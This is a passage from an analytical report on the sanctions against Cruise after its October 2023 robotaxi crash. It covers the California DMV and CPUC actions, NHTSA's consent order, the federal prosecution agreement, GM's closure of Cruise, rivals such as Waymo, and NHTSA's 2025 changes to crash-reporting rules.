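| DMV suspension | October 24, 2023 | Unsafe vehicles, and safety information that Cruise misrepresented or left out | None | No driverless cars in California until Cruise corrected the deficiencies |
| CPUC settlement | June 20, 2024 | Misleading the commission | $112,500 | New reports on crashes and stalled cars |
| NHTSA consent order | September 26, 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million | Corrective plan, reports every 90 days, two-year term |
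| Deferred prosecution agreement | November 14, 2024 | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 | Compliance program, annual reports, three-year term |

### The DMV's suspension

The California DMV issued two orders because Cruise held two driverless permits, one for its robotaxi service and one for test cars. The robotaxi order gave two grounds. The first was that the vehicles were not safe for the public, based on their performance. The DMV pointed to the pullover maneuver, which had increased the risk of further injury to the woman and may have caused some. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology by not disclosing the maneuver at the October 3 meeting.

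Neither order suspending Cruise's permits cites a missed filing deadline, and Cruise had filed its federal reports on time. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* attributes the suspension to a failure to cooperate with the investigation but omits the first reason the department gave.

The two grounds come from separate paragraphs of the regulation, and either would have been enough alone, so Cruise could lawfully have lost the permit even if it had described everything on October 3. The safety ground was stronger because nobody disputed that the car had driven on with a woman underneath it, while the misrepresentation ground rested on a meeting that the two sides remembered differently.

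The grounds also called for different remedies. To get the permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. It could address the safety ground with new software, as it did in its November recall, but software could not fix its dealings with the department.

The crash car was not operating under the testing permit, so the California DMV (2023) had to explain why it was suspending that permit too. It reasoned that driverless test cars might also respond unsafely when a pedestrian was involved. It also cited a rule against any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and applied it to Cruise's silence at the meeting. That omission alone could have justified a suspension, but the regulations the DMV quoted oblige it to suspend a testing permit immediately only when the safety of people on the road requires it.

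Cruise could ask for a hearing within 5 days on the deployment permit and within 60 days on the testing permit, but neither request would have paused the suspension. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set length and did not affect Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver. The department gave no reason for that exception, but it is consistent with the safety ground for the suspension, because a safety driver would probably have had time to brake during the roughly seven seconds that the car dragged the woman.

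### The CPUC's case

Under CPUC rules, the DMV's order automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. On December 1, 2023, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma and Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason ordered Cruise to show why the commission should not also punish it. In the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), they accused the company of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days, from October 3 until the day before it handed over the video. They also objected to Cruise's October 24 blog post, in which the company claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators.

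The accusation rested mainly on the commission's Rule 1.1, which forbids anyone doing business with the commission from misleading it or its staff. A company can break this rule unintentionally by leaving out an essential fact, which fits Cruise's phone call to the commission on October 3. Cruise conceded at a later hearing that good faith was no defense.

A second accusation was weaker. Cruise's permit required it to send the CPUC copies of all reports required by DMV regulations. The ruling treated the DMV's suspension as proof that Cruise had broken a DMV reporting requirement, and quoted the rule on acts or omissions that make testing too risky. But that rule does not mention reports, and it covers test cars, while the car in the crash was a deployed one. It is hard to identify any report required by the DMV that Cruise failed to send to the CPUC.

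The ruling listed several possible penalties. If each of the 15 days counted as a separate offense, the maximums were as follows:

| Section of the Public Utilities Code | Maximum per offense | Maximum for 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5411 | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| 5378(b) | $7,500 | $112,500 |
| 2107 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |

On January 5, 2024, Cruise (2024) offered to pay $75,000. The amount equals 15 days at $5,000, though the company did not explain how it had arrived at it. It acknowledged only that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns" about the information it gave. It also offered to send the commission:

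- its federal crash reports for California, at the same time as it sent them to NHTSA
- a report modeled on the state's OL 316 form for any crash in which a deployed car caused or suffered damage or someone was hurt
- a monthly list of deployed cars that had blocked a lane or stopped near a rail crossing until staff came to fetch them
- its answers to the DMV's questions about getting its permits back

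The second item would have covered collisions involving deployed cars, which the state's collision reports left out, but only for Cruise. The monthly list only partly addressed San Francisco's complaint from the previous summer because, like Cruise's earlier count, it left out stopped cars that the company got moving remotely.

Cruise wanted to settle the case through the commission's mediation program. Mason refused in the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), because Cruise was the only party and would be negotiating "against and with itself". He asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500 or more. After he pressed Cruise on this at a hearing on February 6, it raised its offer to $112,500.

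Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum penalty the CPUC could impose, which is true under section 5378(b), the provision for charter-party carriers. Section 2107 would have allowed $1.5 million, but it applies to public utilities where the law provides no other penalty, so Cruise would have had a good argument against it. Section 5378(b) lets the commission fine a carrier instead of suspending or revoking its permit. The commission lost little by choosing the fine, because the DMV's suspension already kept the driverless cars off the road.

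San Francisco opposed the settlement. The city's transport agency argued in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) that the commission was relying on reports Cruise had paid for, which the city considered inaccurate and incomplete. It wanted an acknowledgment of what had happened and public access to the new reports. Its most useful proposal was a standard for giving the commission complete video and audio after a crash. Cruise offered almost entirely written reports, although officials had learned of the dragging from the video.

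The judge accepted the modified settlement on June 20, 2024, according to the CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). Cruise still needed its DMV permits, so the settlement did not put its robotaxis back on the road, despite The Drive's headline. That November the CPUC (2024) required every operator of self-driving passenger cars to send crash reports to it and NHTSA at the same time, within one day of a collision. Cruise had already agreed to simultaneous reporting in its settlement.

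### NHTSA's consent order

NHTSA officials signed a consent order with Cruise on September 26, 2024. A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and duties set by a regulator. The agency asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its one-day and ten-day reports, and that leaving it out violated the General Order. Cruise agreed to the terms, but the order contains no admission.

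Cruise corrected the record on November 3. At the General Order's maximum of $26,315 per violation per day, the two reports could have cost it these amounts:

| Report | Filed | Days until correction | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day | October 3 | 31 | $815,765 |
| Ten-day | October 11 | 23 | $605,245 |
| Both | | 54 | $1,421,010 |

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, which is $78,990, or about 6%, above this total. NHTSA did not publish a calculation and may not have reached its figure this way. It had some reason to ask for more, because the settlement also dealt with four other reports that Cruise had amended. Once Cruise had paid and the order had expired, the company would also be free of civil penalties for everything it had filed under the General Order up to the settlement.

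The maximum penalty for all those reports may have been much higher, since one report left incomplete for a year could bring up to $9.6 million. But the four crashes were minor, and NHTSA collected roughly as much as the law allowed for the two reports on the October 2 crash.

Cruise had 60 days from the order to submit a plan for improving its crash reports. The plan had to promote objective reporting that described what the ADS had done. This addressed the main fault in the October narratives, which covered the Nissan's part in the crash more fully than the Cruise car's.

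Other terms went well beyond crash reports. Every 90 days, Cruise had to tell NHTSA about:

- the number of cars it had operated in each zip code, the miles they had driven, and whether they had a safety driver
- software updates that it expected to affect the driving
- known traffic violations, including those that had not led to a citation
- the benchmarks it used to judge safety, including any that would make it reduce its operations

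The mileage figures filled a gap in the General Order, since NHTSA would now have both crash and mileage data for Cruise. However, the company had stopped its driverless fleet eleven months earlier, so the reports would have covered little driverless driving.

Cruise also had to meet with NHTSA every 90 days, with General Motors representatives attending. The agency could shorten the interval for reports and meetings to 60 days. The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by up to a year. It also bound Cruise's parents and successors, so General Motors could not end the duties by reorganizing the company.

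### The deferred prosecution agreement

The consent order settled only civil penalties and left other parts of the government free to act. On November 14, 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco filed the false-record charge and a deferred prosecution agreement. They agreed not to pursue the case if Cruise met certain conditions for three years. The case came from an inquiry by the FBI and the Transportation Department's inspector general.

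Both federal cases concerned the same one-day report. For a civil penalty, NHTSA needed to show only that the report was incomplete, but the criminal charge also required intent. Cruise admitted that intent in the criminal agreement, the only one of the three settlements in which the company admitted breaking the law.

Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on it to prosecutors each year. If it failed to do so, prosecutors could proceed with the charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it had considered the seriousness of the offense, Cruise's cooperation and the changes the company had made. Cruise received credit partly for promptly telling the government about its internal investigation, though it did so only after learning that the government had opened its own.

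The terms that prosecutors announced did not include an independent monitor. Prosecutors would judge Cruise's progress largely from the company's own annual reports. That is odd, given that Cruise had just admitted to giving the government a false report, but the threat of prosecution makes it more reasonable, because Cruise had already accepted responsibility and would have found the charge hard to fight.

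### The settlements after Cruise closed

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement. Both federal settlements still had more than a year to run. The consent order required Cruise to send NHTSA a final report in late June 2026, and its two-year term was due to end around September 26, 2026. NHTSA could extend the term by sending Cruise a written notice with its reasons at least 30 days before the term ended.

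NHTSA does not appear to have announced an extension or a formal end to the order, which most likely expired. The agency could have extended it without a public announcement, since it had to notify only Cruise. But an extension would have served little purpose, because Cruise had no cars on public roads by January 2025.

The prosecution agreement should run until November 2027. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced dropping the charge early or reviving it. Cruise LLC still exists as a legal entity, so they still have a company to hold to the agreement. In September 2026 Cruise was fighting a class action by General Motors investors in a Michigan federal court, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*. But Cruise no longer operates cars, so a safety compliance program can do little there.

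### Were the fines too small?

The payments were tiny compared with Cruise's losses, which Drive Tesla Canada's *Cruise Offers $75,000 Settlement and Improved Reporting To Settle Probe* puts at more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023. At that rate, Cruise lost as much as all three payments combined in less than seven hours. General Motors' settlement with the injured woman was worth at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal, nearly four times the total. The criminal case drew similar criticism, including in the Courthouse News headline *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

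Carmakers had paid far more than Cruise for deceiving NHTSA. Toyota accepted a $1.2 billion penalty in 2014 for misleading the agency and consumers about cars that accelerated unintentionally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. General Motors itself agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million on charges that included concealing facts from NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Both companies also had to accept an independent monitor.

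Those cases involved defects in cars the companies had sold to the public, so a much smaller fine for one false report about one crash is reasonable. The General Motors case also gives some reason to doubt that large fines work, because eight years after that settlement, a company General Motors controlled gave the same agency a false record. To its credit, General Motors pushed Cruise to correct the report.

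The CPUC penalty was the maximum under the statute written for carriers like Cruise, and the NHTSA penalty was about the maximum for the two October reports, so criticism of the amounts is mostly criticism of the law. The limits depend on how many days a violation lasts, not on what the company left out, so the maximum for a month-long omission is the same whether the report leaves out a dragged pedestrian or a broken headlight.

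Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* reports that when Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, it argued that it had already faced a "swift and extensive" reckoning after the crash. By then it had lost its driverless permits, its chief executive and a quarter of its staff. The DMV's suspension was the heaviest of the four sanctions because it stopped the business for as long as the agency was dissatisfied.

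The suspension doesn't necessarily deter companies from leaving things out of their reports. The DMV could have suspended Cruise on safety grounds alone, and a company that expects to lose its permit either way has a reason to withhold information.

Suppose a hypothetical company would lose $500 million if regulators suspended it. If it fully describes a bad crash, they might suspend it. If it leaves out the worst part and they find out, they always suspend it and fine it. The table shows how likely discovery must be before a company that cares only about money would do better to tell the truth.

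| Chance of suspension after full disclosure | Fine for the omission | Honesty is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | 99.6% |
| 50% | $2 million | 49.8% |
| 50% | $100 million | 41.7% |
| 20% | $2 million | 19.9% |

Raising the fine from $2 million to $100 million makes a modest difference, while treating honest companies more leniently makes a much larger one. The threat of losing a permit can therefore deter omissions, but only if regulators are clearly less likely to suspend a company that tells them everything and are likely to discover what a dishonest one leaves out.

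Some evidence suggests that honesty would have helped Cruise. After the fire-engine collision in August 2023, the DMV accepted a 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead of suspending its permits. It suspended them 11 days after receiving the full video of the October crash, which suggests that the pullover maneuver alone did not decide the suspension. But the October crash was much more serious than the August one, and the DMV may have spent those days studying the video.

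Cruise was almost certain to be caught, because NHTSA already had the full video when the company filed the false report. Anyone weighing the odds of being caught would have reported the dragging. A larger potential fine would probably not have changed the minds of the report's reviewers that afternoon, but it might have persuaded Cruise beforehand to assign the review to someone who knew the facts.

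An omission would be less likely to be discovered if a company did not share its video. San Francisco's proposal to require complete video after a crash would have addressed that problem and would probably deter omissions more than a larger fine.

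## Cruise's closure and the caution of its rivals, 2023 to 2026

Cruise never carried passengers in a driverless car again after October 26, 2023. The DMV's suspension covered only California, but the company stopped its driverless cars everywhere, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business. Some of what other developers have done since then looks like caution prompted by Cruise's failure, but most of it began before the crash or has a better explanation, and Waymo has grown far larger than Cruise ever was.

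### The halt, the dismissals and the return with safety drivers

Cruise had driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Houston, Austin, Dallas and Miami, according to SFist (2023). It announced the nationwide halt on X, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust "even if it means doing things that are uncomfortable or difficult" (Fortune, 2023). It added that no new incident had prompted the decision and that cars with safety drivers would keep running in all six cities. Six days earlier, though, NHTSA had written to Cruise about five new reports of cars braking with nothing ahead of them. In mid-November Cruise took the supervised cars off the road too.

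Kyle Vogt resigned as chief executive on November 19, and his co-founder Daniel Kan left the next day. In mid-December Cruise dismissed nine senior people, among them the chief operating officer, the chief legal officer and the senior vice president of government affairs, who had all helped handle the crash. Cruise based the dismissals on an early analysis of its response to the crash, about six weeks before Quinn Emanuel finished its inquiry. In the same week it cut about 900 jobs, or 24% of its staff.

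Cruise returned to public roads in April 2024, when people began driving its cars around Phoenix to map the streets. In May the cars started driving themselves there with safety drivers aboard, and Cruise added Dallas and Houston over the summer. It hired a new chief executive, Marc Whitten, in June, and in August it agreed to offer rides through Uber's app from 2025. In the fall it sent a few cars back to California, to Sunnyvale and Mountain View, under the testing permit that the DMV had not suspended. No other developer cut back its operations as much in these years.

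### Why General Motors stopped paying

General Motors executives had said repeatedly for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back, Mathews (2024) wrote in Fortune when the company reversed itself. The company's December 10 announcement, *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), gives two reasons: expanding the business would take too much time and money, and the robotaxi market was "increasingly competitive". It does not mention the crash, the suspension or the criminal charge that Cruise had settled less than four weeks earlier.

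General Motors owned about 90% of Cruise and had agreements to raise its share above 97%. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance, starting from Super Cruise, its Level 2 system. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts the price of control in 2016 at $581 million. Estimates of total spending since then run from nearly $10 billion (IoT World Today, *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*) to more than $10 billion (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). In February 2025 General Motors completed the takeover and cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff.

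The stated reasons are believable, because other carmakers and suppliers made similar decisions about ventures that had no comparable scandal. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, a year before the crash. Ford had concluded that profitable self-driving cars were a long way off. In January 2024 the parts supplier Aptiv said it would stop funding Motional, its robotaxi venture with Hyundai. Like Cruise, both companies were losing a great deal of money and had no date for making a profit.

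But the competitive reason for closing Cruise was tied to the crash. In August 2023 the CPUC gave Cruise and Waymo the same permission on the same day. Cruise then spent more than 13 months without a driverless car on the road, while Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and then in Los Angeles. Much of the gap that General Motors saw in December 2024 opened during the suspension. General Motors also cut Cruise's 2024 budget by about $1 billion soon after the suspension, which made it harder to catch up. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) describes the discrepancies in Cruise's reporting as contributing to the closure, which seems right. General Motors might have given up anyway, as Ford did, but probably later.

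### California and Waymo's expansion

Waymo would likely have been the first company affected if the Cruise case had made California's regulators warier of the whole industry. On January 11, 2024, 11 weeks after suspending Cruise, the DMV allowed Waymo to run driverless cars in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Eight days later, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares there.

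The commission's staff did not decide within the first 30 days, so the application was suspended, potentially until June 19. Insurance Journal explained that any application not approved in 30 days is suspended for up to 120 days, and Waymo called this a standard step. The commission's notice, quoted by ABC7 News, gave the reason as a need for further staff review. News reports nevertheless made the suspension sound like a reaction to safety fears. KTVU's *Waymo expansion into San Mateo, Los Angeles counties gets approved* linked it to complaints from local leaders and to a cyclist whom a Waymo car had hit and injured that month. The staff approved the request on March 1, ten days after the suspension began.

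CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), the staff decision approving Waymo's expansion, records 81 supporting responses and five protests. Los Angeles's transport department wanted cities to have more data and more authority over the cars. San Francisco's transportation authority wanted the commission to approve expansion only in steps. A taxi drivers' group argued that the commission had wrongly left vehicle safety to the DMV. The staff replied that the protests tried to reopen settled policy and that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars drove safely. The commission had answered San Francisco's objections to Cruise in much the same way in August 2023. The decision does not mention Cruise's crash, but reporters connected the two, as in The Hill's *California authorizes expansion of Waymo's driverless car services to LA, SF peninsula* (2024). On June 20, 2024,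 the day the Cruise settlement went through, the commissioners upheld the staff's approval.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of all four of Waymo's requests for driverless service with fares.

| Waymo's request | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
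| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

Of the four reviews, the one that came soonest after Cruise's crash was the shortest. The first request is not comparable because it needed a vote of the commissioners, but the other three went through the same staff procedure. The slow review in 2026 had its own causes. In May, staff asked Waymo for more information about how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders when service broke down. San Diego's transit agency had already protested that Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025.

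City governments wrote letters soon after Cruise's suspension, possibly in response to it. On November 1, 2023, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass told the CPUC that cities had "little to no input" on where the cars went, according to Smart Cities Dive. Officials in San Mateo County backed a state bill to give local governments more control. San Diego's transit agency was still complaining about the lack of local input in 2026, and the CPUC's staff rejected the complaint again.

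### How rivals behaved

Waymo began driverless rides in Los Angeles within two weeks of the CPUC's approval. By September 2026 it served the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), though Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

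Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars by then, whereas Cruise had told the CPUC in 2023 that it ran 300 in San Francisco at night. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Cruise's disgrace does not appear to have slowed Waymo, the industry leader.

Waymo opens cities in stages. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it let people in gradually after tens of thousands had signed up. But it was already doing this in the suburbs of Phoenix, where it gave driverless rides to a selected group before opening them to the general public in 2020. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to ordinary riders until November 2025, and Cruise's crash, at 18 miles per hour on a city street, seems unlikely to explain the delay.

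Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has spoken in favor of both growth and caution. "It is imperative that we scale," she said in October 2025, according to O'Kane's *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (2025). The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that in the same interview she said Waymo slows down and resets "all the time", and gave the example of a pause to fix cars that were blocking emergency vehicles. San Francisco's fire department had complained about blocked engines months before Cruise's crash, so that pause seems to have been more a response to pressure from the city than a lesson from Cruise. In 2026 she told Stanford students that it takes "a tremendous amount of discipline" to resist pressure to grow quickly, according to The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of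 autonomous vehicles*. Waymo's reported plan to multiply its fleet by five in 14 months suggests that this discipline has limits.

Recalls are better evidence of an effect, though still ambiguous. Waymo first recalled software in February 2024, four months after the crash and three months after Cruise's own recall. The Washington Times (2024) mentioned it among the safety concerns surrounding the expansion request. Cruise's example may have pushed Waymo to issue a recall instead of just updating its software. But the collisions behind that recall happened only in December 2023, so Waymo could not have recalled its software for that defect earlier. Companies had also recalled self-driving software before the October 2023 crash. Pony.ai did so after the 2021 crash in California, and Cruise had done so twice.

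A software recall does not have to slow a company down. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because they could drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It opened in three more cities a little over two months later. In December 2025 it had recalled software that let its cars pass stopped school buses. NHTSA then opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

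Waymo also publishes its crash record on a website, and Mawakana has urged competitors to do the same. The site dates from 2024, but Waymo had already published a detailed account of its crashes in 2020. However, Herger notes that the company does not disclose how many cars it runs in each city, a figure outsiders would need to judge how much street space and emergency-service time the cars take up.

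Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, was slower than Cruise before the crash and stayed slower afterwards. It began giving rides to employees in early 2023 and had no commercial service when Fortune (2024) interviewed its chief executive, Aicha Evans, in July 2024. Asked about coming after Waymo and Cruise, she said that being first in technology sometimes "has been good" and sometimes has not. She could just as easily have said this before Cruise's crash. Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in 2026, after three years of free rides, according to Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*. Much of the wait was due to the federal exemption it needed before it could charge, because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals.

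In May 2024, Motional cut about 40% of its staff and postponed its driverless service until 2026. Aptiv had withdrawn its funding that January, and Motional could no longer afford its earlier plan. Because the delay came seven months after the Cruise crash, it is the clearest example of how easily a lack of money can be mistaken for caution.

Tesla, by contrast, went ahead with a new robotaxi service. In April 2024, six months after the crash, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would unveil a robotaxi, and the service opened in Austin in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to watch over the ride, a precaution that Cruise had given up before October 2023. Tesla began removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026. It had reason to start with them regardless of the crash, because it had no record of driverless service and developers had used safety drivers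 for more than a decade.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

Competitors had most reason to learn from Cruise about disclosure, and a crash in Santa Monica, California, offers a comparison. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a 9-year-old girl who ran into the road near her elementary school. She reported minor injuries.

| | Cruise, October 2, 2023 | Waymo, January 23, 2026 |
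|---|---|---|
| First account to NHTSA | Next morning | Same day |
| Written federal report | 17 hours after the crash | 5 days after |
| First public statement by the company | About 3½ hours after | 5 days after |
| Car's movement after the impact | Left out of the statement and the report | In the public statement |
| Important fact missing from the public statement | The dragging | The school |

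Cruise was faster on two of the first three measures. The federal deadline had changed from one day to five between the two crashes, so Waymo's written report on January 28 came on the last day allowed, and the rules did not require its call on January 23. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) confirms both dates. The agency opened an investigation the day it received the report.

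Waymo published its own account that day too. It told Semafor that it had also given the details to a local journalist on the day of the crash, but Semafor reported that the wider public first heard of the crash through the post. Waymo wrote in the post that NHTSA had told the company it intended to investigate. Waymo therefore went public when the news was about to come out anyway, so the post is weaker evidence of openness than the call to NHTSA.

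The content of Waymo's account was better than Cruise's. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched the girl, stayed stopped, and later moved to the side of the road. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) supports this. Video shows the car braking and stopping in its lane almost immediately after the impact. An employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Koopman had recommended this sequence after the Cruise crash, with a person checking before the car moves. It is not publicly known whether Waymo adopted it because of Cruise or had always done it that way.

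The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* reported that police said there were no injuries, but Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that Waymo had told NHTSA of minor injuries.

The post nevertheless calls the girl a "young pedestrian" and never mentions a school, leaving out what NHTSA most wanted to examine. According to NHTSA's summary, the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. The NTSB reported that the car had left a 15-mile-per-hour zone about 40 feet and two seconds before the impact and was in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone.

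The post's main claim is that an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. The comparison takes the car's speed and position as given. A careful driver passing a line of stopped cars outside a school might have been going slower before the girl appeared, and the 14 mph figure would then not apply. Exponent's comparison for the Cruise crash also took the car's speed as given. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's car was cautious enough for the setting, as well as what it did after the impact.

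Waymo told NHTSA promptly and described what its car did after the collision, which Cruise had taken a month to do in writing. Waymo still wrote its public account to show the car at its best. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies self-driving cars, criticized Waymo for not being open enough with its data recently, though he thought a car moving faster would have hurt the girl much more.

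KQED also describes a federal report on a November 2025 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. According to the report, the car stayed on his foot until emergency crews lifted it. Cruise's car, by contrast, had injured someone further by moving after a collision. Waymo told the *Washington Post* that the passenger had opened the door while the car was moving. The report includes what the Waymo car did after the impact, even though it reflects badly on the company, as the federal order had always required.

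These two crashes are not enough to show that Cruise's example changed how Waymo reports. That would require comparing them with Waymo's reports of serious injuries from before October 2023, when it had driven far fewer driverless miles. But developers do have an incentive to report promptly and fully. They all saw Cruise lose its California permits partly over an incomplete account, and calling NHTSA the same day takes almost no effort.

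### Uber's crash and the role of competition

The death of Elaine Herzberg, hit by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018, gives some idea of how the industry responds to another company's crash. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, returned with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020. Toyota paused its tests. But Waymo started a commercial ride service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, in December 2018, less than nine months after the death, and Cruise kept testing in San Francisco.

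After each crash, the company responsible withdrew and eventually left the business, and its main competitor expanded. Uber's crash is also more likely than Cruise's to have prompted precautions such as closer supervision of safety drivers, because Cruise's car had no safety driver.

After 2023, Motional was held back mostly by a lack of money, and Zoox and Tesla mostly by a vehicle or system that was not ready to carry the public on its own. Each company had these problems before Cruise's crash or would have had them without it. The link to Cruise is clearer for regulators, because the CPUC's crash-reporting rule of November 2024 closely follows a term of Cruise's settlement.

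Cruise's collapse may also have affected Waymo's pace. For most of 2024 and 2025 Waymo had no driverless competitor in San Francisco, so it could take its time there without losing riders. This is speculative, but it would explain why Waymo's executives could talk about discipline while the company grew quickly. If this is right, some of Waymo's caution came from having no rival and should fade as Tesla and Zoox expand. Waymo's reported plan for 20,000 cars became public in October 2026, when both companies were already carrying passengers.

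## The federal order rewritten, 2025 and 2026

Waymo had five days to report the Santa Monica crash to NHTSA in writing, whereas Cruise had one day in October 2023. NHTSA changed the deadline in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which it issued on April 24 and put into force on June 16. The amendment ended the one-day report, exempted some minor crashes and cut most follow-up reports. Companies still report crashes so that NHTSA can decide which to investigate.

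The amendment was part of a new federal policy called the AV Framework. According to Sedgwick (2025), a claims-management company, the policy aims to speed up the deployment of self-driving cars and keep the United States competitive with China. The amendment made several changes that the industry had requested in 2021 and NHTSA had then refused, wholly or in part. Peter Simshauser signed it as NHTSA's chief counsel. The 2023 version's list of companies bound by the order names him as general counsel of Motional, so he had worked under the rules he was now relaxing.

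### What changed, rule by rule

| | October 2023 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or trip to the hospital | Report in 1 day, update on day 10 | Report in 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | Report in 1 day, update on day 10, for almost any involvement | Report in 5 days, if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| Towed vehicle | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days for an ADS, none for Level 2 |
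| Any other ADS crash | Monthly report | Monthly report, if damage is above $1,000 or the car hit something |
| Crash that several companies must report | Each company files | One files, unless another has materially different information |
| New information | Monthly update on any reported crash | Monthly update on five-day crashes only, for nine listed items |
| Month with nothing to report | A statement to that effect | Nothing |

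The five days are calendar days, and weekends and holidays do not extend them. The clock still starts at notice.

The order now counts a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, only if a vehicle in the crash strikes them. The 2023 order also counted them if the crash injured them without contact, if it damaged the vehicle they were riding, or if someone blamed them for it. Suppose a cyclist cuts in front of a robotaxi, the robotaxi brakes, and the car behind hits the robotaxi. Under the 2023 order, the company had to report the crash the next day if anyone blamed the cyclist. Now it may have until the middle of the following month, or may not have to report it at all.

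For Level 2 cars, the main reduction in reporting is that a tow alone no longer triggers a report. If a driver using Level 2 assistance hits a guardrail and the car is towed, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the crash unless an air bag went off or someone went to the hospital. NHTSA still requires a report when an ADS crash leads to a tow.

Minor ADS crashes have the most complicated rule. A company must report one if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The rule therefore exempts low-damage crashes in which someone else hit the self-driving car.

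In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a reply to public comments, NHTSA explains that it wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. But the order's wording does not require the car to have been stationary. A crash in which a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind is therefore also exempt from reporting if the damage is small, even though the braking may be a defect. NHTSA wrote to Cruise about this kind of braking in October 2023.

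The same rule leaves some injury crashes unreported. The monthly report depends on property damage, and the five-day report covers an injury only if someone went to the hospital or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. If the driver who bumped the robotaxi sees her own doctor the next day about a sore neck, the company doesn't have to report the crash. NHTSA told commenters that companies must still report these crashes "when there is an injury", which is broader than the order's text.

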